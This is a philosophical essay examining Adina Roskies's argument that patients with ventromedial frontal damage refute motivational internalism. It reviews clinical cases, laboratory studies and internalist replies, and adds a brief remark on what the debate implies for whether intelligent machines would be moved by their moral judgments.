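# Roskies's acquired-sociopathy case against motivational internalism and its bearing on the orthogonality thesis

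## The claim that moral judgment motivates, and Roskies's argument against it

Philosophers disagree about whether a person can sincerely judge that she ought to do something yet have no motivation to do it. Bromwich (2013), in *Motivational Internalism and the Challenge of Amoralism*, describes a man who, on Election Day, cannot decide whether to vote. Shortly before the polls close, a friend persuades him that he morally ought to, but he then announces that he is going home to bed. When the friend asks about the vote, he answers that he knows he ought to vote but cannot see how that gives him a motive to do so. Most listeners would find this baffling, and some would doubt that he had accepted that he ought to vote.

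Motivational internalists generalize that doubt. They hold that, necessarily, anyone who judges that she morally ought to do something is at least somewhat motivated to do it. Motivational externalists hold that the link between moral judgment and motivation is only contingent, so the man in the story is strange but possible. If he is sincere and has no motivation to vote, he is an amoralist, meaning someone who makes sincere moral judgments but is not moved by them at all.

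Philosophers had mostly discussed amoralists in thought experiments before Adina Roskies argued, in *Are ethical judgments intrinsically motivational?* (2003), that some neurological patients are real amoralists. Her examples are people with damage to the ventromedial (VM) frontal cortex, the lower middle part of the frontal lobes. Such damage can impair a person's social conduct and decision making, a condition known as acquired sociopathy.

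Internalists and externalists both accept that motivation usually follows moral judgment and shifts when the judgment shifts. Connie Rosati, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006), illustrates this with a woman who protests outside an abortion clinic until an opponent convinces her that abortion is permissible. Everyone would expect her to stop protesting. The internalist Michael Smith argues that externalists can explain the change only by crediting her with a standing desire to do whatever is right. He calls that desire a fetish, because good people care directly about justice or about those they love. The externalist Sigrún Svavarsdóttir replies that a desire to be moral can exist alongside direct concern for others and help to produce it. David Brink, another externalist, adds that sympathy may be so deep a part of human psychology that moral motivation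 is widespread and predictable without being necessary. The two sides disagree about whether exceptions are possible, so the frequency of moral motivation does not settle the dispute.

### Three claims that cannot all be true

The dispute matters beyond moral psychology because internalism conflicts with two claims that many philosophers find attractive together. One is that moral judgments are beliefs, which can be true or false. The other is the Humean theory of motivation, which holds that a belief can motivate only in combination with a desire. The belief that an antibiotic will cure an infection, for example, motivates only people who want the infection cured. Humeans explain this by the different functions of beliefs and desires. A belief should change to fit the facts, but a desire aims to change the facts, so it can persist even when they don't match it.

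If moral judgment guarantees motivation and no belief can do so unaided, then moral judgments are not beliefs. Many philosophers have drawn that conclusion and used it against moral realism, roughly the view that there are moral facts for people to be right or wrong about. John McDowell and Thomas Nagel instead reject the Humean theory, while Brink, Peter Railton and Richard Boyd keep it and reject internalism. Smith tries to keep both, along with the claim that moral judgments are beliefs, by weakening internalism until the three no longer conflict. Jon Tresan suggests that motivation might merely be a condition for calling a belief "moral", as being married is a condition for being called a husband, in which case the belief need not produce the motivation. Refuting internalism outright would deprive opponents of moral realism of one of their main arguments.

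### Outweighed and absent motivation

Contemporary internalists accept that other motives can outweigh the motivation that comes with a moral judgment. Their claim is weaker than the view J. L. Mackie attributed to Plato, that knowledge of the good would overrule every contrary inclination. In the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral psychology, empirical work in* (2012), Joshua May imagines someone who believes he should drive a friend to the airport but invents a prior commitment to get out of it. He may still have felt some motivation to go, which self-interest outweighed. Showing that someone acted against his moral judgment is therefore not enough to refute internalism. A counterexample needs a person who makes the judgment and has no motivation to act on it.

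Depression is the everyday condition that comes closest. Bromwich describes a mother with postpartum depression who firmly believes it wrong to neglect her baby but cannot bring herself to keep to regular feedings. She may have some motivation that her illness overwhelms, or she may have none. Strong internalists, who allow no exceptions for irrational, ill or otherwise abnormal agents, have to say either that a trace of motivation remains or that she is not really making the judgment. Conditional internalists restrict the thesis to agents who meet some condition, so they can say that she fails the condition and is not a counterexample. Smith's condition is practical rationality, James Dreier's is psychological normality, and a looser version requires only that other things be equal.

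### Roskies's dilemma

Roskies argues against the strong form of internalism. *Patients With Ventromedial Frontal Damage Have Moral Beliefs* (Roskies 2006) repeats the formula from page 55 of her earlier paper: if an agent believes "that it is right to φ in circumstances C", it follows that he is "motivated to φ in C", where φ stands for any action. Rosati lists three features that Roskies attributes to the thesis. The link between moral belief and motivation is necessary, so it holds for every agent capable of moral belief. It depends on the content of the belief, so motivation that came from fear of punishment or a wish to please the neighbours would not count. It is also specific to moral beliefs, since ordinary beliefs carry no motivation of their own.

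Roskies argues that internalists must either qualify their thesis until it is too weak to be philosophically interesting or keep a substantive thesis that the evidence shows to be false.

The case for the first half concerns how to read Smith's condition. On his version, a person who judges an act right is motivated to do it unless she is practically irrational. If being practically rational means wanting to act as one judges best, the thesis reduces to the claim that people who want to do what they judge best will want to do what they judge best. That is true by the definition of "rational", and we learn nothing about moral judgment from it. The thesis is also no longer specific to moral judgment, since someone who is rational in this sense and judges that it would be best for her own sake to see a dentist will also want to go, though her judgment is not a moral one.

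Roskies finds the other qualified versions trivial as well, and this is easy to see with the claim that moral judgment motivates "other things being equal." Unless its defenders say in advance which things must be equal, they can respond to any example of someone who makes a moral judgment but isn't moved by saying that something wasn't equal, so no case could count against them. Externalists could also accept the claim, since they too think that people are ordinarily moved when nothing interferes.

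This half of the dilemma is weaker than it looks, because Smith's view is trivial only if he has no better account of rationality than the one Roskies supplies. He does offer another, in terms of what a person would want if she were fully rational. Roskies also allows, near the end of the 2003 paper, that some versions of internalism may be consistent with the evidence, though she thinks they are problematic or not yet worked out.

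The Japanese ethicist 樫 (2012), in *脳神経科学のメタ倫理学的含意* ("The Metaethical Implications of Neuroscience"), objects that Roskies has picked a thesis hardly anyone holds. Expressivists think moral judgments express attitudes and don't regard them as beliefs, and Kantians apply their thesis only to rational agents. This objection is partly right but overstated. Bromwich defends internalism without any exception clause and argues that philosophers retreated from that version too soon. Strong internalism has lost popularity partly because of apparent amoralists.

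### The patients as a counterexample

The other half of the dilemma is an argument with two premises:

1. VM patients make genuine moral judgments.
2. They have no motivation corresponding to those judgments.
3. So the link between moral judgment and motivation is not necessary, and strong internalism is false.

Roskies supports the first premise by pointing out that the patients learned their moral concepts before they were injured, use moral words as they did then, and give the same answers as other people. She compares them to people with damage to the hippocampus, which is needed to form new memories. These people keep their earlier memories, and nobody doubts that they believe what they remember. She supports the second premise with the patients' conduct and their lack of a skin conductance response, a bodily sign of arousal, when they see emotionally charged material.

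The second premise has to mean that the patients' moral judgments don't motivate them at all. Leary (2017), in *Defending internalists from acquired sociopaths*, states internalism as the thesis that anyone who judges she ought to do something is "somewhat motivated" to do it, and notes that Roskies takes the patients to be "entirely unmotivated" by their judgments. A patient with a faint moral motive that was always outweighed by his other motives would behave very badly, but his case would be consistent with internalism.

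Roskies anticipates several objections to using the patients as a counterexample to internalism. One is that they might have lost all motivation, not just moral motivation. She answers, in 樫's account, that they look for food and drink when hungry or thirsty, seem to want company, and wish to do well financially. Their judgments of beauty and taste also survive, which counts against the suggestion that they have trouble with evaluation of every kind. And if they seldom turn violent, a moral motive need not be restraining them, since habits formed before the injury could keep them from gross violations without any moral thought.

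Roskies concedes that the patients are also bad at looking after their own long-term interests. Jasser (2017), in *Motivational Internalism and Normativity*, argues from this that their response to norms in general is impaired, including their response to moral norms. This does not help strong internalism, which holds that moral judgment guarantees motivation in every possible agent. A patient unmoved by his moral judgments refutes that thesis even if other norms also fail to move him. The broader impairment is more useful to a conditional internalist, who can cite it as grounds for treating the patients as exceptions.

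A single case is enough because of the kind of claim internalism is. Write J(x) for "x judges that she morally ought to φ" and M(x) for "x has some motivation to φ". Strong internalism is then

□∀x (J(x) → M(x)),

which reads: in every possible situation, everyone who makes the judgment has the motivation. One actual patient, a, of whom J(a) and not-M(a) are both true, makes this false, since whatever is actual is possible. Millions of people who are moved by their moral judgments do nothing to repair it. Had internalists claimed only that moral judgment usually motivates, a few people with brain injuries would be outliers and the claim would stand. Roskies puts the positive side of this in terms of wiring: moral belief leads to motivation in most people because one part of the brain activates others, and a causal connection of that sort can be cut.

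### How evidence can bear on an a priori thesis

Most internalists take their view to be a truth about the concept of moral judgment, discovered by reflection, rather than a prediction about brains. On that understanding, an amoralist is as impossible as a married bachelor. Externalists reply that they can easily conceive of amoralists. The two sides had been repeating these points for years when Roskies turned to clinical evidence.

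Bromwich explains why imaginary cases have not settled the debate. She says a counterexample must be plausible and must not be something internalists can accommodate equally well. Invented amoralists tend to fail the second condition, she argues, because we learn only that they sort acts into right and wrong correctly, which is not enough to show that they understand the difference. She borrows an example from the philosopher Tyler Burge, of a man who identifies sofas without error but is convinced that they are works of art or religious objects on which people hardly ever sit. He applies the word correctly but doesn't understand what a sofa is, and an amoralist might similarly fail to understand what wrongness is.

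Real patients are conceivable, so they pass the first condition, at least as people who talk one way and act another. They do not automatically pass the second, because an internalist can still say that what they make only resembles moral judgment. But she now needs a reason for saying so, and if her only reason is that the patients are unmoved, she has assumed internalism in order to defend it. The man's theory about sofas shows as soon as he talks about them, whereas VM patients say ordinary things about right and wrong. Internalism is a thesis about every possible agent, so it has consequences for actual ones, and its defenders must account for the people who seem not to fit it. I think this is the best way to understand Roskies's claim that evidence is relevant to a question usually treated as a priori.

 

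Internalists may answer that they are only reporting what people mean by "moral judgment". That claim can be tested, and the results so far are mixed. Shaun Nichols asked students about a psychopathic criminal who knows that hurting others is wrong but does not care, and most said that he really does understand that it is wrong. In another study, which Jesse Prinz cites on the internalist side, people considered a marijuana smoker who calls smoking wrong but feels no guilt and does not disapprove of others who smoke. Most concluded that he does not really think it wrong. 樫 suspects that the answers depend largely on the wording, and that Nichols's students might have answered differently about an acquaintance who breaks an appointment, agrees that breaking promises is wrong, and says "so what?" Ordinary usage seems too unsettled to rule out the patients as counterexamples in advance.

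In 2003 Roskies called the patients "walking counterexamples". Roskies (2018) more guardedly calls them "potential counterexamples" and notes that internalists can try the same replies here that they tried against the imaginary amoralist.

Whether strong internalism is true matters for predictions about intelligent machines. It implies that any machine that genuinely judges that it morally ought to do something would have at least some motivation to do it. If strong internalism is false, a machine could make the same judgment and be indifferent to it.

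## Clinical and laboratory evidence from patients with ventromedial damage

Roskies's argument requires people who make genuine moral judgments but have no motivation to act on them. Her clinical evidence came mainly from Antonio Damasio and his colleagues at the University of Iowa, and much of it concerns one man, whom they call EVR.

### Patient EVR

At 35, EVR was a successful professional with a wife and two children. Surgeons then removed a tumor from the base of his frontal lobes, leaving ventromedial damage on both sides. Afterward, he lost his job because he had become unreliable and disorganized, went bankrupt in an ill-advised business, divorced, began a second, short-lived relationship and moved in with his parents (Schneider and Koenigs 2017, *Human lesion studies of ventromedial prefrontal cortex*).

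Eslinger and Damásio published the case in 1985 and reported that the change had lasted eight years. Because EVR's measured intelligence was superior, some had taken him for a "malingerer", someone who fakes an illness. Patients with damage higher in the frontal lobes, or on their outer surface, had no comparable "impairments of motivation and complex social behavior".

These troubles fit Roskies's claim that EVR's moral judgments had stopped motivating him, but they also fit more ordinary explanations. Blair and Cipolotti (2000), in *Impaired social response reversal*, suspect that a general problem with planning or decision-making caused his bankruptcy. Similarly, someone who can't organize his day can lose his job regardless of what he thinks he owes his employer.

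Damasio's book *Descartes' Error* (1994) describes in more detail a patient called Elliot, evidently the same man. Elliot recounted his ruin without distress, and once said, without being asked, that topics that used to stir strong feelings in him no longer did. Damasio summarizes his condition as "to know but not to feel". Roskies needs the further claim that Elliot had no desire to act on what he knew.

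Damasio and Paul Eslinger began testing the patient's moral knowledge with informal questions, such as whether he would steal if he needed cash and was almost certain not to be caught. He answered much as the laboratory staff would have. Jeffrey Saver then gave him five tasks, and Saver and Damasio published the results in 1991.

| Task | What EVR had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Generating options | Suggest ways out of four predicaments, such as having broken a spouse's flower pot | No deficit |
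| Awareness of consequences | Continue four stories about temptation, such as one in which a bank teller hands over too much money | Better than the comparison group |
| Means and ends | Explain how characters in ten stories reached a social goal, such as making friends in a new neighborhood | Impeccable |
| Predicting outcomes | Pick the likeliest sequel to each of 30 cartoons | Same as the comparison group |
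| Moral judgment interview | Resolve dilemmas, such as whether a man should steal a drug to save his wife's life, and justify the answers | Between stages 4 and 5 of five |

The interview is based on the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's theory of moral development. At stage 1 people reason about obedience and punishment, at stage 4 about social order, and at stage 5 about rights and the social contract. Damasio calls EVR's score excellent because only about 11 percent of middle-class American men reach the highest level by age 36.

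This is the best direct evidence that a patient with ventromedial damage can keep his moral knowledge, but it comes from one man and concerns his judgments about what other people should do. The interview measures how sophisticated a person's reasons are, so someone could score well without having decided anything about his own conduct. None of the five tasks measured motivation.

### J.S. and the difference between moral and conventional rules

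Blair and Cipolotti's patient J.S. was a 56-year-old electrical engineer. A relative described him as quiet and never aggressive before his head injury in 1996. Scans showed damage to both sides of the orbitofrontal cortex, which overlaps with the ventromedial region, and probably also to the left amygdala, which is involved in learning what is threatening. In the hospital he assaulted staff, and he once kept pushing a woman around in her wheelchair while she screamed in terror. He never expressed regret for hitting nurses, and justified his violence by saying, for example, that they had been too slow.

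His excuses make him a doubtful amoralist, since he seems to have thought that the nurses were at fault.

J.S. also matters because Blair and Cipolotti tested whether he could tell moral rules from conventional ones. Moral rules, such as the rule against hitting, protect victims, while conventional rules, such as the rule against talking in class, keep social order. From about age three, children treat moral violations as more serious than conventional ones, and as wrong even where no rule forbids them. Researchers often take difficulty with this distinction as a sign of impaired moral understanding.

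Roskies wrote in 2006, citing Saver and Damasio, that VM patients do not seem to lack the ability to distinguish moral from conventional violations. But none of the five tasks Saver and Damasio gave EVR tests for this ability. Blair and Cipolotti read J.S. nine stories about moral violations and nine about conventional ones, then asked how serious each act was and whether it would be acceptable if no rule prohibited it. They put the same questions to five psychopathic prisoners, five other prisoners, and C.L.A., a patient who also had trouble with planning and self-control but behaved normally toward others.

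| | J.S. | Psychopathic prisoners (average) | Other prisoners (average) | C.L.A. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seriousness of moral violations (out of 90) | 90 | 87.2 | 78.4 | 71 |
| Seriousness of conventional violations (out of 90) | 84 | 79.6 | 29.8 | 26 |
| Moral violations still judged unacceptable without a rule (out of 18) | 18 | 17.6 | 18 | 18 |
| Conventional violations still judged unacceptable without a rule (out of 18) | 18 | 16.8 | 7.4 | 8 |

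J.S. knew that all 18 acts were forbidden, but he condemned the conventional violations even when no rule applied and rated them almost as serious as the moral ones. The psychopathic prisoners made the same mistake.

The apparent conflict in the literature is therefore between a claim that its cited source does not test and one patient's clear failure. J.S.'s injuries extended beyond the ventromedial region, so his failure does not show that EVR would have failed too. But it does mean that Roskies cannot use this distinction to support her claim that VM patients make genuine moral judgments.

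Other tests showed that J.S. had a wider impairment. In one set of stories he recognized only 1 of 11 breaches of social norms, while healthy men recognized 9.9 on average. In another ten stories, each written to suggest that a character would be angry, he never recognized the anger, although he had no trouble working out what characters believed or intended.

### Acquired sociopathy and psychopathy

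Unlike J.S., the psychopathic prisoners could recognize emotions in faces and identify offensive behavior, though they made the same mistake about rules. Their bodily responses were weak only to sad and fearful faces, while his were also weak to angry and disgusted ones. Psychopaths often use violence to get something, but J.S. usually lashed out when someone interrupted his routine. Blair and Cipolotti conclude that the two conditions do not come from damage to the same system.

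May, Workman and colleagues, in *The Neuroscience of Moral Judgment*, call the label "acquired sociopathy" misleading. They write that adults with ventromedial damage are not typically callous or remorseless, but lack the gut feelings that guide decisions, including those about card games and where to have dinner. Greene and Haidt (2002) write that patients like EVR are more likely to hurt themselves than others. J.S. fits the label well but is an unusual case.

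A patient who struggles to choose a restaurant may have trouble turning any kind of evaluation into action. Roskies could still be right that his moral judgments don't motivate him, but his conduct would be poor evidence for this, because the same difficulty could stop him from carrying out plans he was motivated to pursue.

### Skin conductance and the picture experiment

Roskies's more direct evidence about motivation comes from skin conductance responses. Damasio, Tranel and Damasio (1990), in *Individuals with sociopathic behavior caused by frontal damage fail to respond autonomically*, measured these responses in patients with frontal damage. Yang (2019), in *Normative Judgement, Normative Motivation and the Case of VM Patient*, reports that EVR and several other patients saw 40 pictures in each of two runs. Ten showed social disasters, mutilated bodies or nudity, and the other 30 were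 neutral.

In the passive run, the patients only had to look at the pictures. They lacked the normal responses to disturbing or erotic pictures, though they responded normally to a loud noise. In the active run, they had to describe the pictures and say whether they liked them, and their responses to the disturbing or erotic ones returned.

The patients' bodily responses were normal when they commented on the pictures, which is a problem for Roskies. The responses were missing in the passive run, but nobody had asked the patients for a judgment then, so, as Yang argues, they may not have made one. Neither run provides much evidence about moral judgment, since describing a picture of a mutilated body and saying that one dislikes it is not a judgment about what one ought to do.

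J.S. did worse, responding weakly even when he had to rate how much he liked each picture. His average response to threatening objects was about a ninth of the healthy average. He reacted normally to a hand clap and to his own name, so he could produce the response.

### The Iowa Gambling Task

The Iowa researchers also built a card game to reproduce the uncertain rewards and penalties of everyday decisions. A player starts with $2,000 in play money and draws 100 cards from four decks, without knowing in advance how many draws there will be. Every card from decks A and B pays $100, and every card from C and D pays $50, but some cards also carry a loss. The losses in ten cards add up to $1,250 in A or B and to $250 in C or D. Ten cards therefore bring

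- from A or B: 10 × $100 − $1,250 = −$250
- from C or D: 10 × $50 − $250 = +$250

At these rates, a player who drew only from A and B would lose $2,500 over the whole game, more than the starting money, while one who drew only from C and D would win $2,500.

Healthy players favor decks A and B at first and gradually move to C and D. VM patients keep returning to A and B, and did so again when the researchers retested them over the following months. Bechara, Tranel and colleagues, in *Failure to Respond Autonomically to Anticipated Future Outcomes Following Damage to Prefrontal Cortex* (1996), recorded skin conductance during the game. Healthy players developed a response just before taking a risky card, but the patients did not.

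According to Yang, the Iowa group also found that the patients learned which decks were better. If so, they resemble people who know what they ought to do and don't do it. But this "ought" is about winning money, so the game can at most show a gap between knowing what is in one's interest and acting on it. It is evidence about moral motivation only if moral and self-interested judgments lead to action in the same way.

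Failing the game is also a poor marker of acquired sociopathy. J.S. took 76 of his 100 cards from the good decks, while C.L.A., whose social behavior was normal, took 82 from deck B alone. Several studies have found that damage to the upper outer part of the frontal lobes can also impair performance. However, Schneider and Koenigs cite a study of 344 people that linked poor performance most strongly to ventromedial damage.

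### Does skin conductance measure motivation?

The usual objection to Roskies's use of these recordings is that they measure arousal, which can occur without motivation, and motivation can occur without arousal. A sudden clap makes the skin respond before the listener wants to do anything about it. Someone can also be motivated to pay a bill because she thinks she should, and pay it calmly.

In a passage from her 2003 paper that Yang quotes, Roskies defends treating the skin conductance response as a reliable sign that motivation is present. She argues that the response occurs when VM patients act as they judge they should and is missing when they do not.

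Leary's reply, which Yang endorses, uses the card game. A patient who reaches for deck A acts voluntarily, so he has some motive for reaching, yet his skin shows no response beforehand. If a missing skin response meant missing motivation, he would have no motive to reach.

This is a strong reply. Roskies could say that the response tracks only the motivation that comes from a judgment about what one should do, and that the patient's motive for choosing deck A has some other source. She would then need evidence that skin conductance differs with the source of motivation, and these experiments provide none. Bechara and colleagues, who recorded the responses, did not treat them as a measure of motivation. They suggest that the patients lack "value markers", bodily signals that help distinguish choices with good prospects from those with bad ones.

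### Group studies of moral judgment

Later studies raise doubts about the argument's other claim, that VM patients judge as other people do. In 2007 Michael Koenigs and colleagues tested six patients who had acquired ventromedial damage on both sides of the brain as adults. They gave the patients sacrificial dilemmas, in which a person can save several lives by harming someone directly, for example by pushing a man in front of a runaway trolley. The patients accepted such harm more readily than healthy people or people with damage elsewhere in the brain. Schneider and Koenigs list two other studies with the same result.

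*Prefrontal Damage Impairs Judgment of Intent* (2010) extends the finding to simpler cases, such as failed murder attempts. VM patients judged failed attempts to harm someone more permissible than other people did, apparently because they gave more weight to the harmless outcome than to the intention. Participants in this experiment made moral judgments, whereas those in some earlier work predicted what they would do, and people may predict that they would do something they think is wrong.

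These results weaken Roskies's argument that the patients make genuine moral judgments, because she relied partly on their giving the same answers as everyone else. The five tasks given to EVR were not designed to detect differences of this kind. The results do not refute her premise, however, since an unusual moral judgment is still a moral judgment. A utilitarian who approves of pushing the man is still thinking about morality, and a patient who excuses a failed poisoner may sincerely believe what he says.

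One of the dilemma studies also measured skin conductance, pairing moral judgments with a bodily measure. The patients had weaker responses than other participants while they endorsed personal harm. But judging that an act is permissible is different from judging that one ought to do it. Internalists do not claim that people are motivated to do everything they think is permissible, so these weak responses are not evidence against internalism.

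Economic games come closer to testing moral conduct. On average, VM patients shared less money with anonymous partners than other people did, and repaid less to partners who had trusted them. This may mean that their moral motives were weaker, or that they had a different view of what they owed. The experimenters didn't measure how much the patients thought they ought to give.

The evidence of emotional loss is also less uniform than the phrase "to know but not to feel" suggests. Some experiments found that VM patients feel less regret after a losing gamble, but another found normal regret in patients whose damage did not extend to the outer part of the orbitofrontal cortex. A 2011 study found that VM patients reported normal feelings after researchers induced different moods. In *Deficits in Social Knowledge Following Damage to Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* (2005), 20 VM patients were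 worse than healthy volunteers at reading other people's nonverbal expressions of emotion, while nine patients with damage to the upper outer frontal lobes were not.

Some of this variation probably comes from differences in the injuries. The ventromedial region has no agreed borders, and the patients include people with tumors, burst aneurysms and head injuries. A slowly growing tumor gives the brain time to compensate, while a blow to the head usually damages other areas too. EVR had a tumor and J.S. had a head injury, so the differences between them may have little to do with what the ventromedial cortex does.

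The prevailing view of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex has also changed. May and colleagues describe it as a hub that weighs feelings against other considerations before a decision, and they doubt that the feelings originate there. On Roskies's model, the damage disconnects already formed moral judgments from motivation. If the region also helps to combine considerations, damage could affect how a patient reaches a judgment about what to do, as well as what he does about it.

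### Damage in early childhood

People who suffer the damage before they have learned about morality turn out very differently. In 1999 Steven Anderson and colleagues described two adults who had suffered prefrontal injuries before they were 16 months old. Both had normal intelligence and grew up in stable homes with well-adjusted siblings, but they stole, lied and assaulted people without remorse. In the moral judgment interview they reasoned mainly about avoiding punishment, as ten-year-olds typically do. A later study with the sacrificial dilemmas found that people with early damage endorsed plainly self-serving violence to a greater degree than patients injured as adults.

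Roskies infers that people need the ventromedial cortex to acquire moral concepts but not to keep or use them. The contrast between EVR and Anderson's two patients with early damage supports her. It also gives her a reason, independent of their behavior, to credit patients injured as adults with real moral beliefs. However, the comparison involves very few people, and one of Anderson's patients had damage only on the right side, whereas EVR had damage on both sides. The patients with early damage are not good examples of amoralists, since they may never have learned the moral concepts that an amoralist has to apply.

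### Judgment and motivation at the moment of choice

None of these experiments asked patients what they morally ought to do in a situation they were actually in, and then measured whether they were motivated to do it. This is a serious omission because hypothetical questions may miss what the patients have lost. May and colleagues note that patients generally give normal answers about imaginary choices but struggle to decide what to do themselves. A patient may know that it is impolite to describe gory injuries at dinner and still not see that the rule covers the funny hiking story he is about to tell. In that case, he fails to make a judgment about his own situation, rather than making one and ignoring it.

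A modified money game could test whether a patient has a weak moral motive or none. The researcher would ask him how much of $10 he morally ought to give a stranger, then have him divide the money, varying how much giving cost him. If he named a fair share but gave it only when doing so cost him little, he would have a weak moral motive, which strong internalism allows. Roskies needs a patient who sincerely says he ought to give and is indifferent even when giving costs him nothing.

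## Internalist replies and Roskies's answers

An internalist can say that Roskies attacks the wrong thesis, that the patients she discusses do not really make moral judgments, or that they have some moral motivation. The philosopher Jeanette Kennett and the psychologist Cordelia Fine made all three replies in a 2008 chapter, and Roskies and Smith each wrote a commentary on it. Christian Miller outlines the main arguments in his review of *Moral Psychology, Volume 3*, which contains the exchange.

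### Which thesis internalists hold

Kennett and Fine doubt that anyone holds strong internalism, except perhaps John McDowell. They prefer a thesis about in situ judgments, which are judgments about what one ought to do in circumstances one believes oneself to be in now. Their version comes to this:

> Other things being equal, if an agent judges in situ that she ought to φ, she is motivated to φ.

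Smith (2008), in *The Truth About Internalism*, criticizes their formula and defends his own:

> Necessarily, an agent who judges that she morally ought to φ in circumstances C is either motivated to φ in C or practically irrational.

Roskies calls Kennett and Fine's version "too permissive" and "exceedingly weak". The criticism fits the open-ended phrase "other things being equal", but not the restriction to in situ judgments. Someone who agrees from an armchair that bystanders ought to pull a drowning child from a pond has nothing to do at that moment, so her failure to act is not evidence against internalism. The restriction excludes cases like hers, but not the case of a patient who stands at the pond, judges that he ought to wade in, and feels no inclination to.

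Smith names the one thing that has to be equal. With J(x) for the moral judgment and M(x) for the motivation, as before, and I(x) for "x is practically irrational", his thesis is

□∀x (J(x) → (M(x) ∨ I(x))).

A counterexample must now be someone who makes the judgment, has no motivation and is not irrational.

Roskies's charge does not hold against Smith, because by "irrational" he means more than "unmoved by one's moral judgments". *How to Dissolve the Moral Problem* (2024) explains that he analyzes moral judgments in terms of what fully rational versions of ourselves would want us to do. Suppose a woman judges that she ought to visit her sick father. On Smith's analysis, she believes that if she were fully rational, she would want herself to visit him. If she has no desire to go, her desires conflict with that belief. People can have the same fault about their own health or savings, so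 Smith can identify it without mentioning moral motivation, and his version is not too permissive in the way that Kennett and Fine's is.

Smith's reply has two drawbacks. An externalist who thinks that judging theft wrong is, say, a belief about harm to owners will reject his analysis and see nothing irrational in a thief who has the belief and doesn't care. Smith also concedes a good deal to Roskies, because on his view an irrational person can sincerely judge that she ought to act and have no motivation at all. He could accept everything Roskies claims about EVR and keep his thesis. He also has some independent ground for calling EVR irrational, since EVR ruined his own finances as well as his marriage.

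### Third-person and first-person judgments

Kennett and Fine object that Roskies's evidence comes mainly from EVR, and from his opinions about other people. *Metaethics and Mental Time Travel* quotes two of the questions that Eslinger and Damásio put to him. In one, a man with no money steals food for his three starving children. EVR said this was wrong, because the food was not his and he could have begged for it. In the other, a castaway kills his companion for food, is rescued, and later asks a psychiatrist to treat his nightmares. EVR thought the psychiatrist was wrong to refuse, because a psychiatrist's duty is to treat patients, not to judge them.

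These are moral opinions by any ordinary standard, but neither is about what EVR himself should do. Kennett and Fine add that "moral reasoning has rarely been studied in VM patients". Roskies responded by citing further studies. *Metaethics and Mental Time Travel* cites one by Elisa Ciaramelli and colleagues (2007), in which VM patients answered dilemmas about their own actions and gave more utilitarian answers than healthy people. The study meets part of the complaint because it involved more than one patient and asked first-person questions. But a patient who imagines himself beside a runaway trolley doesn't believe he is there, so his answer is still not an in situ judgment.

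Kennett and Philip Gerrans later suggested that VM patients may lack mental time travel, the ability to relive one's past and imagine one's future from the inside. They hold that nobody can make moral judgments without it. On their account, VM patients cannot turn impersonal knowledge into decisions about their own lives. EVR could spend hours comparing restaurants without choosing one, and after listing many solutions to a set of social problems, he remarked that he "still would not know what to do".

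*Metaethics and Mental Time Travel* replies that choosing a restaurant need not involve a moral judgment. EVR also hesitated over other people's choices. Saver and Damasio had to press him before he would say whether a husband should steal a drug to save his wife. Damasio explains both kinds of hesitation by saying that EVR can reason about his options, but that none feels better or worse to him than the others.

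Even if Gerrans and Kennett were right about the patients, internalists would gain little. The externalist Richard Boyd accepts that a person without sympathy would probably be worse at moral reasoning, because people use sympathy to work out what is good for others. Sympathy also makes people care about others, so judgment and motivation would tend to fail together, though only because of how human minds happen to work. If ventromedial damage destroyed both, Roskies would lose her counterexample, but internalists would still need an argument that the link between judgment and motivation is necessary.

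### Judgments in inverted commas

The moral philosopher R. M. Hare gave internalists another way to discount moral statements by speakers who aren't motivated to act on them. In an inverted-commas judgment, someone uses a moral word only to report what others call right or wrong. For example, an atheist who warns a friend that it would be "sinful" to eat before grace is telling him about the hosts' rules, without condemning the act himself. If VM patients use "wrong" in this way, they are reporting other people's moral judgments rather than making their own.

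Roskies's best answer is that the patients had moral views of their own before the injury, and nobody has explained how damage to this part of the brain would turn convictions into reports about convention. She also argues in her 2006 paper that people who cared about seeming conventional would watch their conduct even more than their words, yet the patients behave badly in front of experimenters as well as at home. This argument is less convincing, because saying the conventional thing is much easier than doing it, particularly for someone who has trouble organizing his behavior.

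### Cholbi's denial that the patients believe what they say

In *Belief Attribution and the Falsification of Motive Internalism* (2006), Michael Cholbi concedes more than most internalists do. He grants that the patients reason well about morality, understand moral concepts, are not speaking in inverted commas, and make moral judgments that leave them unmoved, but he denies that they believe the moral claims they endorse. He points out that someone can reason skillfully from a set of claims without believing any of them, because she needs only conditional beliefs of the form "if this is wrong, then so is that".

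Roskies responds with a question: "Is it wrong to sell human beings?" A normal person could reach the answer like this:

1. If it is wrong to enslave human beings, it is wrong to sell them.
2. It is wrong to enslave human beings.
3. So it is wrong to sell them.

Someone who has only the conditional premise can't reach the conclusion. She would be equally ready to say that if enslaving people is fine, so is selling them. VM patients answer such questions the way other people do, so they must be using some unconditional moral premise.

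That argument works, but it doesn't show that the patients believe the premise. A historian of Roman law can say whether a particular sale of slaves was valid by applying rules she finds abhorrent. Cholbi suggests that the patients similarly *suppose* the moral claims they reason from. Roskies's strongest reply is to ask why they would suppose exactly what healthy people believe, and what happened to the beliefs they held before the injury. The damage would have had to erase each moral belief and leave a supposition with the same content in its place, and no account of ventromedial damage predicts that. She also claims that understanding moral concepts is itself moral knowledge, and that knowledge requires belief, but a person can understand the word "wrong" without knowing that any particular act is wrong.

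On Roskies's own model, people need the ventromedial cortex to acquire moral concepts but not to keep them. In a healthy adult, thinking about a moral claim activates emotional and motivational systems by a pathway through this region. Damage in adulthood cuts the pathway but leaves the stored beliefs intact, so the model does not require beliefs to be replaced by suppositions.

Cholbi also argues that the patients' reports about their own beliefs are unreliable. He says that they have trouble interpreting other people, and that a person can justifiably attribute a belief to herself only if she can justifiably attribute it to others. Roskies answers that Fermat knew he believed his last theorem but would have had no justification for attributing that belief to anyone else. She adds that Cholbi misreads the experiments he cites. The patients did poorly at recognizing a faux pas, which requires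 a sense of how a remark will make someone feel, but in the same research they had no difficulty with standard tests of whether a person understands that others can have false beliefs. Much of the evidence that VM patients have lost emotional experience also comes from their self-reports, so Cholbi can't easily reject their self-reports and keep that evidence.

Cholbi also argues that a person believes a claim only if she behaves as people who believe it characteristically behave, and that VM patients don't behave like people who believe they should keep their promises. Roskies asks what "characteristically" means here. If it allows no exceptions, Cholbi has assumed that moral belief always motivates, which is the point in dispute. If it means only that most believers behave this way, the patients may be among the exceptions.

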